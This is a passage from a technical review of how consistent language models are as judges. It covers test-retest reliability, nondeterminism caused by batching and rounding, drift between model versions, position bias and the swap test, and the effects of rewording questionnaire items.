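Suppose researchers use one judge with one wording and simply run it many times. The terms $\nu_j$, $\nu_w$ and $\nu_{jw}$ are now constants, and they disappear into the average. A strict judge and a weak batch of essays look the same. The terms $\nu_{pj}$, $\nu_{pw}$ and $\nu_{pjw}$ still differ from essay to essay, but they come back unchanged on every run, exactly as the quality of the essay does. With $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ for the noise between runs, now separate from $\sigma^2_{pjw}$, the test-retest reliability is

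$$\frac{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pj}+\sigma^2_{pw}+\sigma^2_{pjw}}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pj}+\sigma^2_{pw}+\sigma^2_{pjw}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}.$$

The numerator of test-retest reliability includes the judge's idiosyncrasies as well as differences in essay quality. Suppose quality has a variance of 4, the judge's tastes and the wording's effects on particular essays add 1 each, the three-way interaction is 0, and run noise is 0.5. Test-retest reliability is then 6/6.5, or 0.92, but the share of variance that reflects quality is only 4/6.5, or 0.62. If the judge's tastes were stronger, the test-retest coefficient would be even higher. These data can't show how much of the stable variance of 6 comes from quality, because the design used only one judge and one wording. Checklist statistics such as KR-20 have the same problem, since errors that a judge repeats throughout an answer look like a property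 of the answer.

Comparing several judges reveals differences in severity that rerunning one judge would not. In *CyclicJudge* (Ziyi Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged one another's responses, and their own, on MT-Bench. Differences in severity between judges were not the largest source of variance in the scores for a single response. But averaging over the benchmark's 80 questions divides the variance from questions and noise by at least 80, and does not reduce the variance from judge severity. As a result, judge severity accounted for over 94% of the variance in a benchmark score from one judge.

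Even comparing the judges on a panel with one another does not reveal errors that they all share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, with several prompts each, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. Much of the rest was common to the models and could be detected only by using the outside measure of learning.

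To measure the effect of wording, Louis Zhu specifies a study in which one judge marks the same 210 answers under three paraphrases of the instruction. Zhu simulated it with a judge that never varies under a given wording but shifts between wordings. Repeating a single prompt would give this judge a perfect 1.000, while the three-wording design gave an average $\Phi$ of 0.865, which correctly reflects the shifts. But because three wordings are very few, the estimates from individual simulated studies varied widely, mostly between 0.67 and 0.99.

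## Why the same prompt gets different answers

Sampling causes only part of the noise between runs. When Sunkavalli ran the essay judges at temperature 0, the noise disappeared for only one of the eleven. For the mid-priced and premium models, temperature explained 44% to 61% of the variance between repeats, so roughly half had some other source.

### Token sampling

Sampling is the only deliberate source of variation. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes the software draw the same random numbers again, but the service Sunkavalli used doesn't offer a seed setting.

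A fixed seed guarantees the same answer only if the probabilities are also identical. Suppose "pass" has a 51% chance and the software picks it for any draw below 0.51. A draw of 0.509 then gives "pass", but the same draw gives "fail" in a run where the probability is 50.8%.

### Rounding and batch size

Probabilities can change slightly because computers keep a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Horace He got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines, September 2025).

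Horace He rejects a common explanation for why the order of additions changes between two identical requests, which is that the many parallel threads of a GPU (the processor that runs the model) finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives this explanation. But the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave bit-for-bit the same result 1,000 times, and the operations that compute a model's next token don't normally depend on which thread finishes first.

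The answers depend on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers and two processors. If a request is alone, each processor adds two of its numbers and the total is (a+b)+(c+d). If there are four requests, each processor handles whole requests and computes ((a+b)+c)+d for each. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result seems to vary at random.

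Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU in their experiments. Each of these can change the order in which numbers are added, even without a race between threads, so their results are also consistent with He's explanation.

### How one token changes a whole answer

Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at the point where two runs of one prompt diverged at temperature 0:

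| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The ratio of "need" to "have" is almost the same in both runs, so only the raw score of "know" seems to have changed. It fell by about 0.125, since 49.75/43.91 is $e^{0.125}$. The runs used BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the raw scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one score changed the answer.

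The whole sequence goes like this:

1. Other users' requests change the batch size, and the software adds numbers in a different order.
2. The sums differ in their last digits, and the differences carry through the model's layers to the raw scores of the candidate tokens.
3. At most steps the leading token is far enough ahead that it wins anyway, and the two outputs stay identical.
4. At a near-tie, the top two tokens swap places, and greedy decoding takes the other one.
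5. That token becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later token. The two runs now have different inputs, so they can move apart by much more than rounding error.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, generating 512 tokens per request each time. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but in most outputs a second mismatch followed the first almost immediately.

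In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du (2026) ran six small models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. The margin between the top two tokens predicted the steps at which the chosen token would change, but the error accumulated over 22 layers did not. A judge that outputs only a mark is therefore likely to change it mainly on texts where two marks are nearly tied.

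### Reasoning that takes another path

When a judge reasons before answering, any token of its reasoning can flip and change what follows. If one token in 10,000 flips, a 500-token answer has a 5% chance of containing a flip, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a 63% chance. Many flips only change the phrasing, but others lead to a different method or objection, and sometimes to a different conclusion.

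Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, using greedy decoding on twelve hardware and batch configurations. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning. These figures describe differences between machines, so two calls to the same server would probably differ less. With sampling switched on, answers can diverge without a near-tie, because any early draw can start a different line of reasoning.

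### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which can turn a tiny numerical difference into a larger one in the middle of the network.

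Some implementations also limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. Tokens from other users' requests can then fill an expert and displace a token that would have been routed to it, so the batch affects more than rounding. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either effect contributes to the variation in a hosted model.

### Removing the variation, and the cost

He's remedy, called batch-invariant inference, was to rewrite the relevant GPU programs, or kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A thread on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that in He's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions with the ordinary kernels and only one with the new kernels. The blog post *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that the 80 completions shared their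 first 102 tokens. The new kernels were slower, and according to the forum thread, a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds with them.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method within two weeks. Two follow-ups in 2026 measured higher costs and looked for cheaper methods:

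- Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. When just one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back whenever a token fails to match. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same situation.
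- Zhao and colleagues, working with much larger models, found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the fast kernels, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size. It was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant mode, but it wastes most of its work when few requests are active.

Zhao and colleagues tested their system on models including two mixtures of experts, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the 32 test prompts produced the same tokens whether it ran alone or in a batch. This is weak evidence because the outputs were at most eight tokens long, and Gond and colleagues' outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before diverging. However, the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is much stronger evidence. The accompanying proof assumes that other requests can't affect a request's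 mathematics, and a limit on tokens per expert would violate that assumption.

None of this makes results repeatable on other hardware, with other software versions or in another number format. Higher numerical precision helps with those differences. In 32-bit precision, the 9.15-point standard deviation in Yuan and colleagues' experiment fell to zero, although small differences remained on other benchmarks. Only whoever runs the server can apply either remedy.

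### When repeatability is overstated

Lin warns about caching that returns stored replies. Prompt caching is harmless, because the provider saves its processing of the input and still generates a new answer. When Lin wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic did not return stored replies, but researchers' own software may, for example if it stores replies to save money. Lin suggests switching off this reply storage or adding a unique identifier to every prompt. The identifier has a small drawback, because the prompts are no longer strictly identical and the extra characters could change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

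Greedy decoding makes a model's answers look more repeatable than they are, even when every answer is freshly computed. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 51% and the other 49%. At temperature 0 on a stable server, it picks the first option in all of 1,000 runs, for a flip rate of zero. A model with a 99–1 split would produce the same record. At temperature 1, two runs of the 51–49 model agree about half the time.

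| Temperature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A 51–49 split corresponds to a gap of 0.04 between the raw scores, which is a third of the rounding step that separated "know" from "have". Rounding on a different GPU might therefore reverse the unanimous record, so that the same model chooses the second option 1,000 times out of 1,000.

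The split between answers can be read directly from the token probabilities if the provider reveals them and the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, it has to be estimated from many runs. With 1,000 runs at temperature 1, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 51% from 50%. Reducing it to half a point takes about 10,000 runs. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the model is close to indifferent, which a few dozen runs can show. A preference study at temperature 0 can miss this and report a near-even split as a firm choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the stronger claim that variability between runs is essential to the model.

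### Longer intervals and new versions

A longer interval between tests of a hosted model gives the provider more time to change something. The model name in a request may be an alias that the provider can point to a different model. Lin regards unannounced updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility at temperature 0.

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit of August 2026 checked for silent model changes by having every judge score the same twelve essays at temperature 0 at the start of the study, at the day boundary and at the end. The only change it found was an obvious one, when the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through and all twelve requests failed. The study was too short to reveal much about silent changes over months.

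The audit gives better evidence on how much a new version can matter. It compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays. In the table below, the second column shows the change in average score on the 1,000-point scale, and the third shows the 90% interval for the change in agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa.

| Versions | Change in score | Change in agreement |
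|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in score were larger than chance would produce. The data refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same, because agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. The versions compared were openly named, so the table shows what a silent switch could do but not how often one happens. The comparisons also can't separate the effects of the model's weights from those of the software that served it.

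Judging by the essay scores, a new model version is better treated as a different subject than as the same subject retested, until someone shows otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked essays 56 points below the human average, close to the 55 below of Qwen3 32B, an unrelated model. Sonnet 4.5's successor, Sonnet 4.6, marked them 189 below. The two Opus versions, at 127 and 147 below, look more like one rater on two occasions. The choice also depends on the claim being made. If a school says that "Claude" marks its essays, versions are occasions of measurement and the shifts between them are error. Sonnet 4.6's scores are not a retest, however, if a paper describes Sonnet 4.5 specifically, because Sonnet 4.6 is then another subject.

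Rescoring a fixed set of essays whenever the version changes shows which case applies. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four shifts, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays.

### API and chat sessions

How a model is accessed can also affect how consistent its answers are. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models to rate 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", in two independent sessions. They used three models through the API, and also tested one of these, GPT-4o mini, through the ChatGPT website. Correlations between sessions were all above 0.90 through the API, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 on the website.

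| Ratings by GPT-4o mini | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, English | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Imageability, English | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that researchers should control settings such as temperature, which only the API allowed, but their API and website ratings also differed in how they were scored. Through the API, they averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by probability. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 2 a weight of 0.768, 3 a weight of 0.195 and 1 a weight of 0.037, for a score of about 2.16. When two ratings are almost equally likely, this average changes little between runs, while a single rating from the website can change by a whole point. The gap between 0.98 and 0.66 for the imageability of English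 metaphors therefore reflects both the scoring method and the choice of API or website, in unknown proportions.

The steadier ratings were not always closer to people's. For the imageability of English metaphors, the website's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56 and the API's at 0.42. For familiarity in Italian, the correlations were 0.20 for the website and 0.42 for the API.

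## How consistent language models are as judges

In pairwise judging, a model sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, usually with the option of calling a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a label. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noted that the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of systems. Pointwise judging needs fewer judgments, but they wrote that its scores may miss small differences between answers and probably shift more when the judge model changes.

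### Three studies of repeated verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models judge 761 MT-Bench comparisons three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The prompt asked for a short explanation and then a verdict. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

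*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer questions and many more repeats. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose them to be close in quality. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but few questions were near the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions (28%). The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. Choosing at random among the judges' three options gives a flip rate of up to 67%, though Yagubyan compares the 56% to a coin flip and calls it worse.

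Yagubyan also estimated how many trials a majority vote needs to match the 50-trial verdict. One trial matched it 86.6% of the time, and 11 trials reached 95% on average. For the steadier half of the questions, three trials were enough for 95%. For the rest, 15 trials reached only 90%, and 50 were too few for 95%. More votes can't settle a question on which the judge is evenly split, because another 50 trials might reverse the 50-trial verdict.

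Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers over about 541,000 judgments, and measured retest reliability for 17 of the judges. They set the temperature to 0, suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could, and ran each item three to five times. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, alpha ranged from 0.888 to 0.992, and 15 of the 17 judges exceeded 0.9. Ten of the 17 exceeded 0.9 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

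Alpha and flip rates aren't on the same scale, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often two runs give the same verdict:

| Judges | Temperature | Comparisons | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, the steadiest of the three open-weight judges | 0.6 | 761 from MT-Bench | 61% to 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 29 close pairs | 82% at most |
| Average of 17 judges | 0 | 2,391 from MT-Bench | about 94% |

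Yagubyan's per-question figures imply that two runs disagree more than one time in six. The paper says that one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, but that number is the flip rate, not the rate at which two runs disagree.

### Why the results differ

Temperature has a large effect on consistency. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0, ten times each, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the two MT-Bench studies, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.265 at temperature 0.6, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B had 0.954 at temperature 0. The studies differed in other ways too, including the prompt and the version of alpha, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

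Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Yagubyan's judges ran at a higher temperature, on closer pairs, and still repeated their verdicts more often than Qwen3 did. A likely reason is that Yagubyan asked only for a label in the standard prompt, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges wrote an explanation first, and two of the three were reasoning models. Their reasoning could therefore differ between runs and lead to different verdicts. Yagubyan also tested a prompt with instructions to think step by step on ten questions, and it generally produced more flips. Norman and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for judges with reasoning switched on, so a judge that reasons at length may not have a retest coefficient above 0.9.

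Newer models were not always more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer models were more reliable, but Norman and colleagues measured an alpha on MT-Bench of 0.959 for GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and 0.889 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026. Their most consistent judge was Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also found that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, repeated its verdicts more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

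The scoring format also matters. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges were all more reliable when they only had to say whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, with alphas of 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788. Biskupski and Kleber also asked for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer was harmful, and all 36 of their combinations of model and prompt had at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at temperature 0. Scales with more options leave more room for small changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each answer ten times at temperature 0.7 on five- or ten-point scales, and at least one score in five differed from the most common one.

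Verdicts are also less stable when the two answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that closeness causes both inconsistency between runs and disagreement with people, and that the comparisons responsible for most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking systems. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 2.9% on "easy" questions and 23.6% on "hard" ones, but defined difficulty by the flip rate, so the two groups had to differ. Better evidence would use an independent measure of closeness, such as the gap in human votes.

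### Order effects in the 50-trial study

Yagubyan randomised which answer came first on each trial, so a verdict that changed between trials could have changed because of sampling or because of the order. The two effects are hard to separate because the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote.

A is much more likely to mean GPT-4o-mini's answer than the answer shown first. If A meant the answer shown first, a judge that always chose the same answer would choose A on about half the trials, and its flip rate would be close to 50%. GPT-4o-mini chose A on all 50 trials for ten questions and B on all 50 for another. It would have had to choose by position, regardless of content, on all eleven questions, favouring the first position on ten and the second on one.

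If so, one of the paper's main findings needs a different explanation. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. More likely, the judge preferred those answers because they were its own, and Yagubyan lists self-preference as a possible confound. The paper also reports significant position bias on 24 individual questions, but for GPT-4o-mini these are just the questions on which it gave the same label at least 33 times out of 50.

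On this reading, any real position bias would appear as flips, and the trials at temperature 0 roughly indicate its size. In those trials, GPT-4.1-mini flipped on seven questions, at an average rate of about 33%. If order alone had decided the verdict on those questions, ten trials in random order would give an average flip rate of 38%. Yagubyan attributes these flips to numerical differences on the server, but order effects fit about as well. If order caused all the flips at temperature 0, it would account for about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's flips at temperature 1 and more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's. These shares are uncertain, because at temperature 1 a change of order can also make a verdict less likely without reversing it. Repeating the trials separately for each order would show how many of the flips order causes.

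### Winners that the scores barely separate

Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer on its own, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The two answers to a question differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet when the same judges had to choose between the two, they often picked the same winner in nearly every trial. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices make differences in quality appear where none exist.

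The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The prompt allowed judges to declare a tie, and GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie on three questions. The claim rests on a significance test of whether one model's answers scored higher in general. If GPT-4o gave clearly better answers to half the questions and GPT-4o-mini to the other half, the test would find no difference. The score gaps are also larger than noise would produce. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so two equally good answers with 50 scores each would typically differ by about 0.1.

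A simpler explanation is that comparisons can detect smaller differences than scores can. If one answer deserves 9.2 and another 9.4, a judge limited to whole numbers will usually give both a 9, but it may still prefer the second every time it compares them. Winning 50 out of 50 comparisons shows that the preference is stable, but doesn't measure how large the difference is.

Data from Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. They converted GPT-4's separate scores into winners and ties and compared them with its pairwise verdicts. The two methods agreed 97% of the time when both gave a winner, but 70% of the time when ties were included. The vote counts imply that in about 28% of comparisons one method gave a winner and the other a tie, while the two contradicted each other in less than 2%. *TrustJudge* calls such contradictions "score-comparison inconsistency", meaning that the answer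 with the lower score wins the direct comparison.

The scores looked unreliable in Yagubyan's study, with intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.977 over three runs at temperature 0, with 94% of scores identical. Temperature is one reason for the gap, and the range restriction that Zhu demonstrated is probably another. Yagubyan's answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so there was little variation in quality for the judges to detect. If the answers' quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given a reliability of about 0.92.

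### Position bias and the swap test

The swap test checks for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders and seeing whether it picks the same answer. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal this bias, because it affects every run in the same way. Zheng and colleagues tried the test on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, which even people sometimes found hard to tell apart. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% and favoured the first in 75%. Part of Claude-v1's preference came from the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56%, and it leaned towards the second answer instead.

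Norman and colleagues report two measures from swapped pairs. They measure the share of verdicts that change with the order, and what they call position bias, which is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the first position. A judge can score low on position bias and still depend heavily on order if it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The table shows five of the judges. All figures are from MT-Bench except those in the last column.

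| Judge | Retest alpha | Position bias | Changed after swap | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Only two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox".

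The size of those biases is doubtful. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first position in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second position both times. If there are no ties,

$$P(\text{first position wins}) - 0.5 = \frac{f_1-f_2}{2},$$

so position bias can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change. Qwen 3 8B's 0.192 would require at least 38% of verdicts to change, but only 18.9% did. Ties might explain some of the mismatch. The published figures would also make sense if they were the whole difference $f_1-f_2$, in which case the correct biases would be about 0.10 and 0.06.

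A judge can give consistent verdicts on reruns and still be influenced by the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had a retest alpha of 0.979, yet more than a third of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Measuring this order effect also requires a retest in the same order, because some verdicts may change even without a swap. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7's verdicts changed about as often as Qwen's after a swap, but roughly 11% of MiniMax's would have changed on a rerun in the same order, compared with about 1% of Qwen's. Much of MiniMax's apparent order effect is therefore random variation between runs.

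Norman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary judge that always answers "A". Its answers would match perfectly from run to run, although alpha would be undefined because they never vary. But it would fail every swap test. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, it could get a perfect score, because the standard loading script puts the better answer first in every pair. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order to prevent this.

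Pointwise judges can also be highly repeatable but inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of answers with LLaMA-3-8B and 92.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average human score. LLaMA, the more repeatable model, scored answers 23 points too high on average.

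Position bias also varies with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries from the SummEval benchmark. Among the comparisons that order affected, it chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first only once. Norman and colleagues had found a bias of just 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favored the second position on the summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored it much less. Low bias on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of low bias on another. Pointwise judging avoids this form of bias, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies a related one, in which the order of the score options in a rubric affects the score.

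The swap test can also serve as a correction. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better, and concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts. But a judge whose choice depends on order is right in only one of the two orders, so a single call gets such pairs right about half the time by luck. The correction removes that luck, which arguably makes the lower score a better measure of the judge's accuracy. If ties count as errors, GPT-4o's loss of 11 points implies that order decided its verdict on about 22% of pairs.

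### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

On MT-Bench, raw agreement and kappa differed by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but part of it probably comes from ties in the human judgments, which only kappa seems to count. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement on the same benchmark with and without ties, so their results can be used to estimate how much ties matter.

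GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with ties. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, within the 0.38 to 0.51 range that Norman and colleagues found. Correcting for chance seems to explain only about half of the gap between 85% and 0.49, or about 17 of the 36 points, and including ties explains the other 19. This is only an estimate for a different judge, and Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed after a swap.

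RewardBench has no ties in its human labels, and the gap between percent agreement and kappa averaged only about 10 points there. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement is one half. The reported kappa was 0.745, so chance agreement explains nearly all of the gap on that benchmark.

A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench also doesn't show that models judge worse than people. On the part of the benchmark that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, human raters had an alpha of only 0.478, although their raw agreement was 82.7%.

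### How often people agree with themselves

A model's retest reliability is most fairly compared with how often people repeat their own verdicts on the same material. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that benchmarks for generated text contain no such data, although fields such as essay marking and clinical diagnosis routinely collect it. They recommend having human judges rate the same items twice.

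Yagubyan compares the models' 86% self-consistency with the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench. The 86% is how often one judge matches its own usual verdict, while the 81% is how often two different people agree, excluding ties. The comparison therefore can't show whether models are more consistent than people.

If repeated verdicts are independent, however, people agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as they agree with one another, because differences in taste only reduce agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 63% of MT-Bench verdicts when ties counted, so people should agree with themselves on between 63% and 100% of those verdicts. Qwen3's 61% to 74% is near the bottom of that range. The 94% average for Norman and colleagues' judges could be higher or lower than the human rate.

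## Rewording the question and reordering the options

Claims about a model's attitudes should still hold when the question is reworded, but rewording is a fair test only if the new question means the same thing as the original.

### What counts as a parallel form

In classical test theory, two versions of a test are parallel if everyone has the same true score and the same error variance on both. Applied literally to a model, this definition can't detect inconsistency, because any difference in average answers would prove that the two wordings weren't parallel. Researchers therefore have to establish equivalence without looking at the model's answers. They can argue from meaning, treating two questions as parallel if anyone who understands both must give matching answers to be consistent. They can also ask people whether the versions mean the same, or measure how often people's own answers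 change between versions.

The table lists common changes, starting with those least likely to alter the meaning.

| Change | Example | How the meaning could shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation | "Your answer:" becomes "Your answer?" | Hardly at all |
| Option labels | "Yes" and "No" become "True" and "False" | "True" suits facts better than attitudes |
| Option order | The scale starts with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree" | Not logically, though the first option may look like the expected one |
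| Synonyms | "cruel" becomes "brutal" | "Brutal" suggests physical violence |
| Sentence structure | Killing "can never be right" becomes "is always morally wrong" | An act might be neither right nor wrong |
| Negation | "I am an extrovert" becomes "I am an introvert", and the answer should reverse | Someone in between could reject both |

Even careful paraphrases can change a question. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard test of people's moral values, contains the statement "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reworded it as "For a good society, justice is essential." Someone who puts peace first, but thinks a good society needs both, should disagree with the original and agree with the new version. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general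 point that giving different answers to two paraphrases is not a failure if they can legitimately be read differently.

Rewording an option can also change its meaning. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave models medical allocation decisions in which the third option was "decide randomly". Models chose it in 79.3% of trials, compared with 77.8% when it read "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it read "flip a coin". All three wordings describe a lottery, and the share varied by less than six points. The share fell to 59.1% when the option read "decline to choose". Declining differs from holding a lottery, so at least some of that drop is reasonable.

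### An early warning about questionnaires

*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 693 questions from 39 psychological questionnaires. Each question asked the model to accept or reject a statement in one word, and the temperature was 0.

Changing only the prompt's final colon to a question mark left just 60% of answers the same, averaged over 15 models. However, this figure seems to count unusable replies as changed answers. For example, Falcon-7B stopped giving valid answers when a single space followed the colon, and its share of unchanged answers was also zero. GPT-4 kept 88% of its answers when the question mark replaced the colon.

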